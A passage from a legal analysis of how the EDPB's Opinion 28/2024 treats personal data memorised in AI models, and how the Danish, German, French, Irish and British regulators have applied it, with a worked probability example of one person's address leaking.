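One speaker thought authorities should look at outliers rather than at what is statistically likely, and mentioned the journalist whom a chatbot had linked to the crimes he reported on. Barczentewicz objected that a few such cases in a model with hundreds of billions of parameters were "a drop in the ocean", and that a law applied on that basis would regulate almost everything. But the number of parameters is a poor measure of whether a model holds personal data, just as the number of documents in a hospital archive doesn't determine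 whether it holds a particular patient's record.

Barczentewicz was more persuasive on the difficulty of proof. Like Rosenthal, he pointed out that a personal detail in an output may come from the prompt or from a guess. He accepted that models also retain facts about public figures, and perhaps about private people who appear on several websites. But he knew of no technique that would find all or even most of these facts, so testers discover isolated examples without learning how common they are. He therefore preferred to judge developers by how they build a model rather than by tests on the finished product. The same difficulty counts against developers, who would have to show that their model contains no personal data.

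In the second session, industry representatives argued that retraining a model each time somebody objects would be disproportionately expensive. They preferred to let people opt out before training. Civil society groups answered that companies that profit from AI must also pay to uphold people's rights, and that the GDPR's right to object applies once processing has begun. This dispute partly depends on the first topic, because if a finished model holds no personal data, people have no data in it to object to.

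Several groups also put their views in writing. Industry associations welcomed the event in eco's *Joint industry statement on the upcoming EDPB Opinion on data processing*, but doubted that a fast-track opinion was the right instrument for such a complex subject and suggested that more extensive guidelines might have suited it better. Privacy International argued in its *PI submission to EDPB on AI models* that developers had trained their models without an adequate legal basis, and that authorities should not permit technology that cannot respect people's rights just for the sake of innovation.

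In *Response to the letter on European Data Protection Board (EDPB) statement*, Talus (2024) invited the European Commission's AI Office, which helps enforce the AI Act, to a technical meeting on 21 November where the Board's staff and members were preparing the opinion. The Irish authority had asked the Board to leave the AI Act aside, but consulting the office was sensible because the same companies have to comply with both that Act and data protection law. Other participants had no comparable opportunity.

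### The vote and the missing papers

The Board declared the final discussion confidential, but its minutes include the vote. According to the EDPB's *100th Plenary meeting* (2025), 26 EU members voted for the opinion, one voted against and one abstained. The two authorities present from outside the EU were also in favour. The minutes do not name the member that voted against or the one that abstained, or give their reasons. There is no evidence that either was Denmark or Hamburg, and Hamburg had no vote of its own.

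The minutes also list some of the points the members still had to settle that day. The members added an opening statement on the benefits of AI, a passage on using data to avoid bias, and a reference to the AI Act. They amended the text on what people can reasonably expect to happen to their data, and on developers that continue to use a model they trained unlawfully. None of these points concerns whether models hold personal data. The expert subgroups that prepared the draft may have settled that question beforehand, but the members also discussed other comments that the minutes do not describe.

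The minutes do not include earlier drafts or describe how the Danish or German authorities argued, so they do not show whether anyone changed their mind or why. They mention the stakeholder event but not whether it changed the text. In January 2025, Ketterer asked the Board for documents such as notes of the event (*Protocol of stakeholder event on “AI models” (4th Nov 24)*, 2025). The Board first replied that the request was too imprecise, then released four documents.

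The Irish request became public after the opinion appeared, when Michael Veale, who co-wrote a 2018 article that the Irish authority had cited, filed an access request for it (Veale, in *Irish DPC Request on AI Models referred to in Opinion 28/2024*). The Board released a redacted copy, with a passage missing directly after the authority's list of open questions about models and personal data. Until then, outsiders had only the authority's press statement and, from December, the parts quoted in the Board's opinion. The law firm Gibson Dunn's *Unboxing the EDPB Opinion on AI Models* (2024) criticised the procedure's lack of transparency and asked whether the Board should rely on individual authorities to frame questions of such wide importance.

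## What Opinion 28/2024 says

Paragraphs 27 to 58 of the opinion deal with whether an AI model is anonymous. The EDPB wrote them for authorities assessing a particular model, so they consist mainly of a test and a list of evidence to ask for. The opinion does not cover several parts of the GDPR, including the stricter rules for sensitive data such as health records.

### From "absorbed" data to a test for each model

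The Board first considered a model's purpose. Developers build most models to draw conclusions about new cases, often about people whose data the developers never had. But under paragraph 29, a model meant to give out personal data from its training, such as the voice imitation model mentioned earlier, is never anonymous. Showing that attacks fail doesn't make it anonymous, because it gives out the data when it works as intended.

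Other models may retain personal data even though nobody intended it. In paragraph 31, the EDPB wrote that such data can remain "absorbed" in the parameters, represented by mathematical objects that may differ from the original data but still retain the information. An authority may conclude that a model is not anonymous if somebody can obtain information from it about an identifiable person in the training data, by means reasonably likely to be used.

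The word "absorbed" is vague but practical. Hamburg and its critics had argued over whether a model "stores" anything, but under paragraph 31, nobody has to find where the parameters hold Anna Berg's birthday, as long as someone could realistically extract the date. The Board's legal explanation is thin. It argued in paragraph 37 that information can relate to a person even when it is encoded so that only software can read it. It did not discuss Hamburg's reading of the case law or explain why a model's tendency to produce a date is already information about Berg before anyone asks for it.

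In paragraph 34, the Board answers the Irish question by saying that models trained on personal data "cannot, in all cases, be considered anonymous". The Board tells authorities in the next sentence to decide case by case, so the quoted phrase does not mean that no such model is ever anonymous, though it could be read that way on its own. Velli (2025), in *Processing Personal Data in the Context of AI Models*, accordingly describes the Board as avoiding an all-or-nothing approach.

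The research that the EDPB cited supports this limited answer. The Board listed six publications on extraction and, in a separate footnote, eleven works on inference. The second list includes the 2023 attack on ChatGPT, which the first omits. It also includes *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, by Zhang and colleagues, which is in some tension with the other works. The Board reported no extraction rates and did not compare the studies.

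### Two ways to get the data out

Under paragraph 43, a model counts as anonymous only if two likelihoods are insignificant for any person whose data the developer used in training. The first is the likelihood that someone could extract personal data directly from the model, with little or no use of its query interface. The second is the likelihood that someone could obtain personal data through queries, "intentionally or not".

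A model can pass one test and fail the other. The 2023 experiments on ChatGPT showed that a chatbot may reveal little in ordinary use while its parameters still hold memorised text. A company may also keep its model's parameters secure while its public chatbot gives a private person's home address to anyone who asks.

The word "insignificant" comes from the Court of Justice, which used it in *Breyer* and in a 2024 judgment, *OC v Commission*. The test covers only people in the training data, so a model does not fail it simply by making predictions about new people, though it could fail the 2014 test for inference that way.

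In paragraph 38, which is less precisely worded, the EDPB told authorities to check that no output "relates to" the people in the training data. No large language model could pass that test if it were taken literally. If a user types in Anna Berg's birthday and asks for a greeting card, the card relates to Berg, who may well be in the training data, even though the user supplied the date. Paragraph 43 avoids most of this problem by referring to personal data *obtained* from queries. It is the better guide, since the Board presented it as the summary of its reasoning.

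### One person in a million

The words "for any data subject" do much of the work in paragraph 43. An invented example shows why.

Suppose a developer trains a model on the records of a million people, and the model memorises Anna Berg's address and nothing about anyone else. Each time somebody asks for her address, the model has a 1% chance of giving the right one, independently of earlier answers. The chance that her address stays hidden after *n* queries is 0.99ⁿ, so the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. An average over the million people assumes that somebody asks about each of them equally often.

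| Queries about each person | Chance that Berg's address leaks | Average chance over all million people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.01 in a million |
| 10 | about 10% | 0.1 in a million |
| 100 | about 63% | 0.63 in a million |
| 300 | about 95% | 0.95 in a million |

After 100 queries, the average probability of a leak is still below one in a million, which most people would call insignificant, but for Berg a leak is more likely than not. Software can send 100 queries in minutes, so the effort would deter almost no one.

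Under paragraph 43, the result depends on Berg's figure, so the model is not anonymous. The executive summary leaves out the words "for any data subject", so someone who reads only the summary might think a low average is enough. Clyde & Co's *Artificial Intelligence and Data Protection* (2025) takes the stricter reading, that the probability must be negligible for each person. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), still a draft, have since confirmed this reading for datasets. Under them, a dataset is anonymous only if the likelihood of re-identification is insignificant for everyone in it.

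The example leaves out whether the attacker would recognise the right answer, and the opinion does not cover this either. If a hundred queries return one correct address and 99 different invented ones, the correct one doesn't stand out. In the 2026 draft, the EDPB describes somebody who infers the salaries of a large organisation's staff but gets only one right with significant confidence, and can only guess which one. The draft does not count that as a successful identification. So Berg's 63% matters most if the attacker can check the answers, for example against a public register, or if the correct address comes up repeatedly while the wrong ones vary.

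### Whose means count

Paragraph 40 refers authorities to the 2014 opinion on anonymisation and its three risks of singling out, linking and inference. If a developer can exclude all three, the model may be anonymous. If not, the authority must thoroughly evaluate the risk of identification, which the Board expected to be necessary for most models. In the peer-reviewed article *Identifiability, as a Data Risk*, Stalla-Bourdillon (2025) reads this as confirming that a developer has two alternative ways to prove anonymity. On that reading, a developer whose model fails one of the 2014 tests could still prove that it is anonymous.

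The thorough evaluation under paragraph 41 covers the training data, including how unusual its records are, as well as the model and the training method. It also covers the setting in which the developer releases or uses the model, any additional information that would help to identify someone, and the factors Recital 26 already mentions, which are cost, time and technology.

Under paragraph 42, authorities must also consider who might try to obtain personal data from the model, including the developer and "unintended third parties" who could realistically gain access. Stalla-Bourdillon considers this particularly important because the Court of Justice's judgments had concentrated on the people expected to use the data. In *Breyer*, for example, the Court had no reason to consider a hacker.

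As a result, an authority can reach different conclusions about whether the same model is anonymous, depending on how it is deployed. If a hospital keeps a model on an internal server for a few employees, an authority may accept less testing than if the hospital publishes it, because anyone could then attack it with unknown methods. The hospital still has to consider theft and accidental disclosure of an internal model. If the model leaks, an earlier finding that it was anonymous may no longer hold.

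The Board did not directly answer one of the Irish authority's background questions, which was whether it matters that a developer deletes the original training data. Stalla-Bourdillon notes that the Board never required deletion and suggests that a developer might be able to keep the data if it separates them effectively from the model. That would be more lenient than the Working Party's 2014 position on companies that keep the raw data behind a dataset stripped of identifiers. But the suggestion rests only on the Board's silence, and a developer that holds both the model and its training data is better placed than anyone to recognise what the model has memorised.

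### What a developer has to show

Paragraphs 49 to 58 list the evidence an authority may ask for, beginning with the model's design. The developer should explain how it chose its sources, whether it left out unsuitable ones, and how it removed or disguised personal data before training. It should also explain how it limited overfitting and, "crucially", whether it used techniques such as differential privacy. Measures that stop the model from giving out personal data in its answers also count, but the EDPB warned that they may do nothing against direct extraction.

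The authority then looks at audits, such as reports on the code and a theoretical analysis of the chosen safeguards, and at tests of the finished model. The tests can cover membership inference, model inversion, regurgitation of training text and attempts to reconstruct records. The documentation should say who ran the tests, how, and with what results. It should also compare the number of parameters with the amount of training data, which gives a rough idea of how much the model could memorise.

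None of these items is compulsory or decisive. The Board also pointed out that a successful test is evidence only of resistance to the attack it covers. The phrase "any data subject" creates a second limit, because testing a sample of people can miss others who are exposed. Suppose the developer of the invented model picks 10,000 of the million people at random, tests each of them perfectly and finds no leak. Berg had only a 1% chance of being in that sample. At the usual 95% confidence level, the clean result is compatible with about 300 exposed people in the whole training set. To have a 95% chance of including Berg, the developer would have to test 950,000 people.

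Developers can improve their tests by focusing on the people most at risk, such as those with unusual records or whose details appear many times, but testing alone will rarely justify a claim about everyone. Differential privacy fits the legal standard more closely because its guarantee applies to each training record, although the guarantee weakens for someone who appears in many records.

Under paragraph 57, if an authority cannot confirm from the documentation that the developer took effective measures to anonymise the model, it may find that the developer has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance. The authority does not need to extract personal data from the model first.

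### When the training was unlawful

The last Irish question was what happens to a model after unlawful training. The answer depends almost entirely on whether the model is found to be anonymous, as three versions of one example show. In each, a developer trains a customer service model on personal data without a legal basis.

Suppose a developer trained a model on personal data without a legal basis, the model retains some of that data, and the developer runs it itself. If an authority orders the developer to delete the data, the developer can no longer use that data in the model. Without such an order, later use is not automatically unlawful. The authority has to decide whether training and use serve separate purposes and how far the missing legal basis for training affects the lawfulness of the use. If the developer relies on legitimate interests for running the model, the earlier breach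 weighs against the developer, for instance because people had no reason to expect this use of their data.

If a bank acquires the same model, it has to check the model's origins, and the EDPB expects a more detailed check where the bank's use creates greater risks for the people in the training data. Under the AI Act, providers of high-risk systems have to declare that they comply with data protection law, but the bank can't treat that declaration as conclusive. If the bank relies on legitimate interests, the authority also considers how serious the developer's breach was and whether there are filters or access limits that the bank cannot bypass.

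In the third version, the developer anonymises the model before anyone uses it. If the developer can prove this, the GDPR does not apply to operating the model, and the breach in training does not affect it. The GDPR does apply to what customers type into the finished product, but the breach in training does not make that processing unlawful.

In *KI und Datenschutz*, a presentation on the opinion, the lawyer Schulz (2025) asked whether unlawful training "infects" later use. He answered that it can when the developer keeps using the model, that it tends to be possible when another company takes the model over, and that it does not happen with an anonymous model. The news article *EU data watchdog sets terms for AI model's legitimate use* (Armangau, 2024) reported that models developed with illegally processed data may not be deployed, but the Board laid down no such general rule.

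### What the earlier positions won and lost

The Board rejected Hamburg's main thesis, that no large language model holds personal data. Hamburg had also dismissed membership inference and model inversion as irrelevant, but the Board put both on its list of tests. Hamburg had wanted authorities to produce "handfeste Beweise" (solid evidence), as Schulz put it, that a model contains personal data, while the Board expects the developer to show that it doesn't.

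Hamburg's third thesis was that a breach in training does not affect later use of a model, and the Board agreed for models that are demonstrably anonymous. The Board also accepted part of Hamburg's technical description, that models usually contain no records that someone could isolate or link directly, but it did not accept Hamburg's legal conclusion.

The Board's default is nearly the opposite of the Danish authority's "clear starting point" that a model is not personal data. Authorities should assume that a claim of anonymity needs thorough evaluation. Denmark had treated a successful attack as a possible breach that left the model's status unchanged, whereas under paragraph 43 the likelihood of such an attack determines that status. But the simple statistical models that Danish municipalities may have had in mind still have a good chance of being found anonymous.

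The Opinion's attention to queries fits Rosenthal's argument that a prompt can identify a person, and its distinction between public and internal models reflects his view that the user matters. The Board did not go as far as he did, because it also considers outsiders and unintended uses. A company that wants to use a model only to tidy up contracts therefore cannot rely on its intentions alone. The Board also did not go as far as Baden-Württemberg's idea of limiting a provider's responsibility to questions it can expect, but it did adopt that authority's preference for examining each case.

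The opinion also helped critics concerned about false statements, because paragraph 37 covers inaccurate personal data that a model has inferred statistically. That would include the accusations against the journalist. The NGOs that wanted developers to stop using personal data altogether were less successful, since the EDPB accepted that some models can be anonymous and that legitimate interests can sometimes justify training.

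### No number

Regulators and industry mostly welcomed the opinion. Infosecurity Magazine reported that Dale Sunderland, one of Ireland's data protection commissioners, expected it to enable consistent regulation and help his authority with the many complaints about AI it had received. In IAPP's *EDPB opinion sheds light on lawful AI training, DPA discretion*, Eduardo Ustaran, a partner at the law firm Hogan Lovells, called the Board's view pragmatic.

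The Board did not say how low a likelihood must be to count as insignificant, whether one in a thousand or one in a million. The industry association CCIA, which read the opinion as confirming that companies can train models on personal data, still asked for more legal clarity, as Armangau reported. EDRi, a network of digital rights organisations, complained in *The EDPB's Rorschach Test* (2025) that everyone could see in the opinion what they wanted to see, and that its ambiguities might help companies evade the rules. EDRi's policy adviser Itxaso Domínguez de Olazábal also feared that national authorities would use their discretion inconsistently.

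The EDPB explained in its press release that it chose guidance for case-by-case analysis because models are diverse and change quickly. A better reason is that a threshold means little unless it also specifies the attack, the attacker's prior knowledge and the number of attempts. In the invented example, the same model has a leak rate of 1% or 63% for Berg, depending on how many times someone asks. A useful standard would have to specify all of this separately for different kinds of model, and be revised as attacks improve.

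The Board could have worked through one or two hypothetical models and said which would pass. This would have been difficult but not impossible, so the criticism still has force here. The Board gave clear examples of models that fail but none of a model that passes. The 2026 draft repeats that the likelihood need not be zero, only insignificant in reality, which doesn't help developers work out a numerical threshold.

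### A burden few developers can meet

Mondaq's *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development* calls the test a "high bar". EDRi's Domínguez de Olazábal accepted that the distinction between anonymous and other models was plausible in theory, but thought it unrealistic to apply at the threshold the Board had set. She worried that a standard nobody can check poorly protects the people whose data are at stake.

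Bitkom's *Datenschutzkonformer Umgang mit personenbezogenen Daten in KI-Modellen* (2025), a submission by a German industry association, points out that many smaller firms adapt compact models rather than build large ones. These firms face the same questions about memorisation and people's rights. But a firm that adapts someone else's model may not have the documents about the model's original training, and it can't reconstruct them.

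Two 2023 decisions described by Stalla-Bourdillon show how strict authorities can be even with ordinary records. Doctissimo, a French health website, said it had anonymised the results of its online quizzes. It had replaced visitors' internet addresses with hashes, which are codes computed from the addresses, but had not used a secret key. Because the number of possible addresses is limited, the company could compute the hash of each one and find the match. The French authority rejected the argument that nobody had demonstrated a risk.

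The Italian case is more worrying for developers. The company Thin collected patient data from family doctors, blocked records with a frequency below ten, had an outside firm measure the effectiveness of the anonymisation, and submitted test results. The authority still found that it had not adequately addressed the risk of singling out. Stalla-Bourdillon suggests that the authority may have been so severe because the company refused to accept any responsibility for the anonymisation. Still, if that much documentation was not enough for a database, a developer can't be confident that it will be enough for a language model.

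One logical objection to the burden of proof is also that the duty to demonstrate compliance applies to controllers of personal data, so the Board seems to assume what it wants to establish. This is easy to answer for developers, because they processed personal data during training, and anonymising those data is itself processing that they have to document. The objection is harder to dismiss for a bank that acquires a finished model. If that model is anonymous, running it does not make the bank a controller of the training data, yet on datenrecht.ch's reading, the opinion imposes extensive checking and documentation duties on later users too.

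A developer that cannot prove its model is anonymous may still train and use it, but has to comply with the GDPR, which includes having a legal basis. A firm that runs a model on its own servers may be able to do this with filters and a complaints procedure, but it is much harder for a developer that has published its model's parameters.

### What a filter is worth

The opinion is unclear on whether an output filter can make a model anonymous if the parameters still contain Anna Berg's address. On a slide that ranked ordinary prompts, expert skills and hacking by difficulty, Schulz left open how much output filters matter.

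Some passages of the Opinion favour filters, listing output measures as evidence and allowing an authority to consider them when it weighs legitimate interests. An October 2025 article from the German legal publisher R&W concluded that the Board relies on measures in the system in every relevant scenario. That reading suits Hamburg's preference for regulating the system instead of the model, but it conflates justifying the processing of personal data with making those data anonymous. A filter may help with the first without achieving the second.

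Paragraph 44 counts against giving filters a broader role in assessing anonymity, because the EDPB required authorities to consider direct access to the model, which a filter does not prevent. Once a developer publishes the parameters, a filter in its own chatbot is therefore almost irrelevant to whether the model is anonymous.

A model that never leaves the developer's servers is a harder case. If outsiders can reach it only through a well-tested filter and are unlikely to steal the file, the likelihood that they will obtain personal data may be insignificant. But the test also covers the means available to the developer, which has the parameters. Having no reason to extract Berg's address would be a weak defence under the 2026 draft, in which the EDPB warns against relying on a lack of motivation because it is hard to prove and can change. Access limits help under the draft, but they do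 not make data anonymous by themselves.

### Breaking the law first and anonymising later

Stalla-Bourdillon considers the treatment of anonymised models probably the most contentious part of the opinion. A company could collect personal data unlawfully, train a valuable model on it, remove any personal data remaining in the model and let others use the result freely. The people whose data the model was trained on would have no rights in it.

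The Board's defenders can point out that the GDPR protects personal data, and that an anonymous model by definition no longer contains any. Authorities can still use their powers against the developer over the training and the anonymisation itself. Anonymity is also so hard to prove that few companies could plan to rely on it.

These safeguards work better against the developer than against its customers. If a bank already has an anonymous copy of the model, the GDPR does not apply to running it, so an order against the developer would not clearly cover that copy. The developer would also have been paid for it already. Whether the rule encourages unlawful training therefore depends largely on how quickly authorities act and whether their fines exceed what the model earns.

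## December 2024 to 2026: national authorities apply the opinion

The authorities that disagreed in 2024 now mostly start from the Board's test, but they have rarely applied it to a particular model and published the result. Since December 2024 they have mainly issued guidance, held consultations and agreed changes with developers. A law firm advising the Danish state applied the test to a commercial product in one of the most detailed analyses so far.

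### Denmark: the models behind Copilot

In 2025, two Danish state agencies prepared a data protection assessment for government bodies to use. It covered Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. In a 48-page memo dated 3 October 2025, Kammeradvokaten, the government's legal adviser, examined for the agencies whether Copilot's language models contain personal data, and how far a ministry must then check that the developer trained them lawfully.

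Kammeradvokaten took much of its technical description from Hamburg's paper. Its example is the Danish politician Lars Løkke Rasmussen, whose name a language model splits into tokens such as "L", "øk" and "ke". The model does not store the full name as text anywhere. But the firm rejected the legal conclusion Hamburg drew from this. It reasoned that fragments and probabilities can still be personal data if a Copilot user can, with high probability, reassemble them into information about a particular person.

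The memo supports the position in the Danish authority's 2023 guidance that an AI model is normally comparable to a statistical report, but qualifies it for large language models because they are known to reproduce personal data. The Danish position therefore still applies to simpler models, whereas the Board expects a thorough evaluation of most claims of anonymity.

The words "with high probability" also depart from the Board's test. A model that outputs Anna Berg's address once in a hundred tries does not do so with high probability, but it may still fail paragraph 43 of the opinion, which requires the likelihood of obtaining personal data to be insignificant for every person. The difference did not affect the result for Copilot, because the firm was thinking mainly of public figures, whose details language models readily output.

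The evidence in the memo is fairly thin. Kammeradvokaten could not find a list of the models that Copilot uses, and Microsoft's Danish office told it only that Copilot depended mostly on OpenAI's newer models. The firm therefore picked GPT-4.5 from the catalogue of the Microsoft service that supplies Copilot. It read OpenAI's published safety tests as showing that GPT-4.5 produced disallowed output in 9% of cases in two categories of sensitive personal data. Those tests measure how well the model avoids answers that OpenAI prohibits. They do not show whether a personal detail came from the training data, the prompt or a guess.

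The firm also relied on Copilot's ability to answer questions about well-known people. But Copilot can draw on a ministry's own documents, so a correct answer does not by itself prove that the model held the information. Rosenthal's experiments with GPT-4o, which he ran without web search, are better support for the same conclusion.

The state agencies had tried to get stronger evidence by sending Microsoft a list of questions based on the Board's opinion. They asked, for example, what tests Microsoft had run to see whether Copilot could reproduce personal data from its training, and what the results were. Microsoft replied on 4 September 2025. In the reply, as quoted by Kammeradvokaten, it referred to OpenAI's documentation for OpenAI's models. For its own models it listed precautions, such as leaving out online directories, removing duplicates, masking personal details and training models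 to refuse certain questions. The quoted reply contains no test results. The Board had written its list of evidence for authorities, which can penalise a developer for not answering. A customer, even a government one, has much less power to insist on an answer.

### Why ministries may use it anyway

If Copilot's models contain personal data, a ministry that uses Copilot processes those data, including data about people who live outside the EU. The Board expects such a user to check whether the developer trained the model lawfully. Kammeradvokaten considered this duty for three uses: internal tasks such as summarising reports, a support chat that answers staff questions about matters such as holiday rules, and drafting letters and decisions in citizens' cases. It concluded that none of these uses would be unlawful.

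Its main reason was that these uses pose little risk to the people in the training data. Ministries do not use Copilot to find out about those people, and civil servants may use only verified information that is relevant to a case. Ministries would also instruct staff not to look up irrelevant individuals. Rosenthal had used similar reasoning about intended use to argue that a company might not be processing personal data at all. The Danish lawyers used it only to justify less checking, which is easier to reconcile with the opinion.

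Kammeradvokaten also gave weight to the suppliers' safeguards, including filters on training data, Microsoft's certification under an international standard for managing AI, and Microsoft's contractual promise to comply with the GDPR. It acknowledged that the companies had collected a very large amount of personal data and that ministries knew little about how they had collected it. But it thought that requiring every user to verify the original collection would make large language models practically unusable, and that data protection law generally allows organisations to place some trust in their suppliers.

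That is a reasonable argument against making each small public body audit OpenAI, but it does not show that OpenAI trained its models lawfully. The memo's weakest point is its treatment of the only official finding at the time. The Board had written that a later user cannot ignore an infringement established by an authority or a court, and the Italian authority had found that OpenAI did not choose a legal basis for training before launching ChatGPT. Kammeradvokaten described that decision, then concluded that there were currently no grounds to assume unlawful training. It could have argued that the Italian case concerned older models, but it did not. The court in Rome annulled the Italian decision in March 2026, which removed this problem for the memo, but the annulment rested only on jurisdiction.

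If another authority finds that OpenAI's training was unlawful, Danish practice suggests that ministries might still be able to use its models. In 2018 the Danish authority held that the tax administration had to delete information that prosecutors had collected in breach of procedural law. In 2024 it allowed the municipality of Helsingør to keep information from a father's illegal eavesdropping, because the municipality was examining whether his child needed protection. The authority considers who obtained the information and how, and weighs the interests on either side. A ministry using a model to help write a speech would therefore have a weaker case than Helsingør.

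The firm conceded that its conclusion was open to doubt and carried some risk of litigation. Its brief also did not cover individual rights, so a ministry would still have to decide how to respond if Anna Berg asked it to erase her birthday from the model.

The Danish authority seems not to have changed its starting point for language models by the time the government's lawyers corrected it, nearly ten months after the Board's opinion. For the authority's practice on AI models, the memo cites only the guidance of October 2023 and the Sønderborg decision of January 2024.

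### Germany: an old thesis and eight new questions

Hamburg's position is harder to establish. Pesch reported that the authority had given up its theses, but the discussion paper was still on its website when the Danish lawyers last consulted it on 1 October 2025. They presented it as Hamburg's view. The authority may have stopped defending the paper without taking it down. The uncertainty may matter less in practice than it seems, because Hamburg had already insisted on output filters for the city's own chatbot.

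In its *Consultation on the data protection-compliant handling of personal data in AI models* (2025), open until 31 August, the federal commissioner (BfDI) started from the opinion's view that models may contain personal data and asked what follows for large language models. The consultation deliberately defines memorisation more broadly than researchers usually do, to include reproductions that are not word for word but help to identify someone. If a web page gives Anna Berg's date of birth in figures and a model writes it out in words, that would count as memorisation, though tests that look only for exact copies would miss it.

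Several of the eight questions address gaps in the opinion. The commissioner asked when a language model could be considered anonymous, what share of its training data a model memorises, and how well existing methods can show whether a model holds data about a specific person. The commissioner also asked developers and users what they do when someone wants to see, correct or erase their data in a model.

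The BfDI's question with the widest consequences was whether a model processes the personal data it has memorised even when a prompt has nothing to do with the people concerned. Suppose a clerk asks a model to shorten a contract. The model may use parameters that help to encode Berg's birthday, although its answer does not mention her. If this counts as processing her data, every prompt could involve the data of people whom the model has memorised, and the clerk's employer would need a legal basis for that. Otherwise, much ordinary office use would raise no issue about the training data, although whoever stores the model might still be processing that data.

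The GDPR's definition of processing includes "use", and the calculation uses the parameters. But it is hard to see how using the model to shorten a contract affects Berg, or what the employer could usefully tell her about it. A few weeks later, Kammeradvokaten concluded that ministries process personal data by using Copilot, whatever they ask it to do.

The commissioner described the consultation as an information-gathering exercise that did not predetermine any outcome. Yet its text already says that, given the volume of training data, complete anonymisation of AI models is "generally not reliably possible", which is much closer to the position of Hamburg's critics than to Hamburg's own. Respondents included Pesch and the industry association Bitkom. The commissioner promised to publish the comments and a report summarising the main results.

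### France: guidance and a testing tool

The French authority, the CNIL, left the status of trained models out of its first AI sheets and addressed it in guidance published in July 2025. The guidance follows the Board's test and starts from the view that the GDPR applies to many models trained on personal data because of what they memorise. A developer that claims the GDPR doesn't apply to its model must document its analysis. Its evidence should include re-identification tests, in which testers attack the model to try to recover information about people in the training data.

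The CNIL gives more weight to filters than the opinion clearly does. It suggests that a company can avoid processing personal data by placing robust filters in the system around a model, even if the model is not anonymous. This could help a company whose staff can access a model only through a filtered service, but it offers little to a company that downloads the parameters.

Re-identification tests are difficult for most companies to run. Researchers usually publish an attack to demonstrate a weakness, with code written for particular models. Two teams that test the same model with different attacks may get results that cannot be compared. In June 2025, the CNIL and three French partners, including the national cybersecurity agency, therefore began PANAME, an 18-month project to develop a common software library for testing the privacy of AI models.

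A shared tool would make claims of anonymity easier to compare and let smaller firms run tests they could not design themselves. It would not settle how low the rate of successful attacks must be for a model to count as anonymous, and developers might protect their models against the attacks it includes but leave them vulnerable to others. Still, it is a more practical response to the lack of a numerical threshold than another general description of the test.

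### Ireland: advice before launch

The Irish Data Protection Commission, which had asked the Board for the opinion, has often dealt with AI developers through supervision. Its report *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes this work with multinational technology companies between 2021 and 2025. Companies voluntarily present a planned product before they start processing personal data for it, and the authority recommends changes to reduce the risks before the product reaches the European market. The report calls this a "quasi-regulatory sandbox" and records a significant rise in AI cases, partly because of generative AI.

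The report lists Opinion 28/2024 among its key terms as the "AI Opinion". Its chapters of legal observations cover transparency, legal basis, the right to object, data minimisation, children and automated decisions, but none is devoted to whether a finished model holds personal data. The Irish supervisors therefore seem to have found the opinion more useful for its answers on legitimate interests than for its test of anonymity.

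This is understandable, since a company that seeks advice before training has no finished model to test. Early supervision can also prevent harm that would be hard to undo, because leaving a telephone number out of the training data is easier than removing it from the parameters. But the process produces recommendations, not formal decisions that set out the evidence and others can challenge in court.

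The authority has other cases that could lead to such decisions, including its inquiry into Google's PaLM 2 and one it opened in April 2025 into X's use of public posts to train its Grok models. But in the X inquiry, it could decide whether the training was lawful without deciding what the finished models contain.

### Britain: commitments from ten developers

The British regulator, the ICO, is outside the Board but reached broadly similar positions. It consulted on generative AI throughout 2024. Its *Response to the consultation series on generative AI* reports that it received "minimal evidence" on measures to reduce the risks of web scraping, the automated collection of data from websites. The ICO left developers to demonstrate that they needed to scrape.

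In 2025 the regulator began supervising the largest developers directly. It selected 11 companies based on their risk of breaking the rules, British market share and use of higher-risk training data. Stan reports in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (2026) that on 8 October 2026 the regulator named ten that had changed their practices or promised to: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Apple, DeepSeek, Cohere and Stability AI. Among other things, the companies are to inform the public more clearly, make it easier for people to exercise their rights and check their own safeguards more strictly. The regulator paused this work with the eleventh company, xAI, when it opened a formal investigation into Grok.

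At the same time, the regulator published its expectations of developers, which cover transparency, legal basis, individual rights, personal data in models and sensitive data. Jameson's *Mind the gap* compares them with the Board's positions and finds broad agreement. Jameson highlights differences in practical detail, in the documents that developers must keep, and in the treatment of sensitive data, but none on whether a model can contain personal data.

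The GDPR prohibits processing sensitive data unless a specific exception applies, and none fits the training of general-purpose models well. A developer that scrapes millions of pages will almost inevitably collect some sensitive data. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a draft for consultation, offers a partial solution based on a judgment about search engines. In Jameson's summary, the strict prohibition may not apply to accidental collection of small amounts if the processing resembles that of a search engine, the developer did not intend to collect such data and could hardly have foreseen that it would, and it takes measures to prevent their dissemination.

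Memorisation matters for the last condition because a developer will struggle to show that it prevented dissemination if its model repeats somebody's diagnosis from a scraped page. The EDPB draft also warns that people could use memorised information for arbitrary purposes, and it includes measures against memorisation among the safeguards that can help justify scraping. A developer therefore has reason to measure what its model retains even if it never claims the model is anonymous.

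The British regulator was more pessimistic about compliance in general. According to Stan, it thinks current training practices still make it hard for developers to comply with the law, and it has raised these problems with the government. Its expectations may still change. Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that regulations in force since 12 May 2026 require the regulator to prepare a code on AI and automated decisions.

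### No decision on a named model

Since the Board's opinion, no authority appears to have formally decided whether a named large language model is anonymous. In October 2025, Kammeradvokaten found no published ruling or authority decision on the lawfulness of OpenAI's or Microsoft's models apart from the Italian decision, which had left the question of anonymity open. The Irish and British reports of autumn 2026 are about supervision and commitments.

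The closest thing to such a decision is the Sønderborg case, which predates the opinion. Several Danish municipalities had developed language models to help with requests for access to public documents by marking names, civil registration numbers and other confidential details that officials might have to remove. The municipalities had also compiled a dataset from their websites. It included the names, email addresses and telephone numbers of staff and local politicians. Sønderborg wanted to publish the dataset and a base model. The Danish authority found that the base model was not itself personal data, so data protection law did not prevent its publication.

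The authority based this mainly on a general description of AI systems as containing only the logic of the patterns they have learned. It told the municipality that, if it learned of attacks, it should secure the model or take it offline. Under the opinion, an authority would want to know before publication whether anyone could extract the telephone numbers. A test might well have been reassuring, because a model that marks names in documents is less likely to produce them than a chatbot is, but the authority's published reasoning does not mention one.

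Eleven days later, the same authority considered a collection of voice recordings for developing Danish speech technology. It found that the recordings were personal data even without accompanying details, because somebody could realistically identify the speakers. To reach this finding, it asked what means of identification were available, the same question the Board now wants authorities to ask about models.

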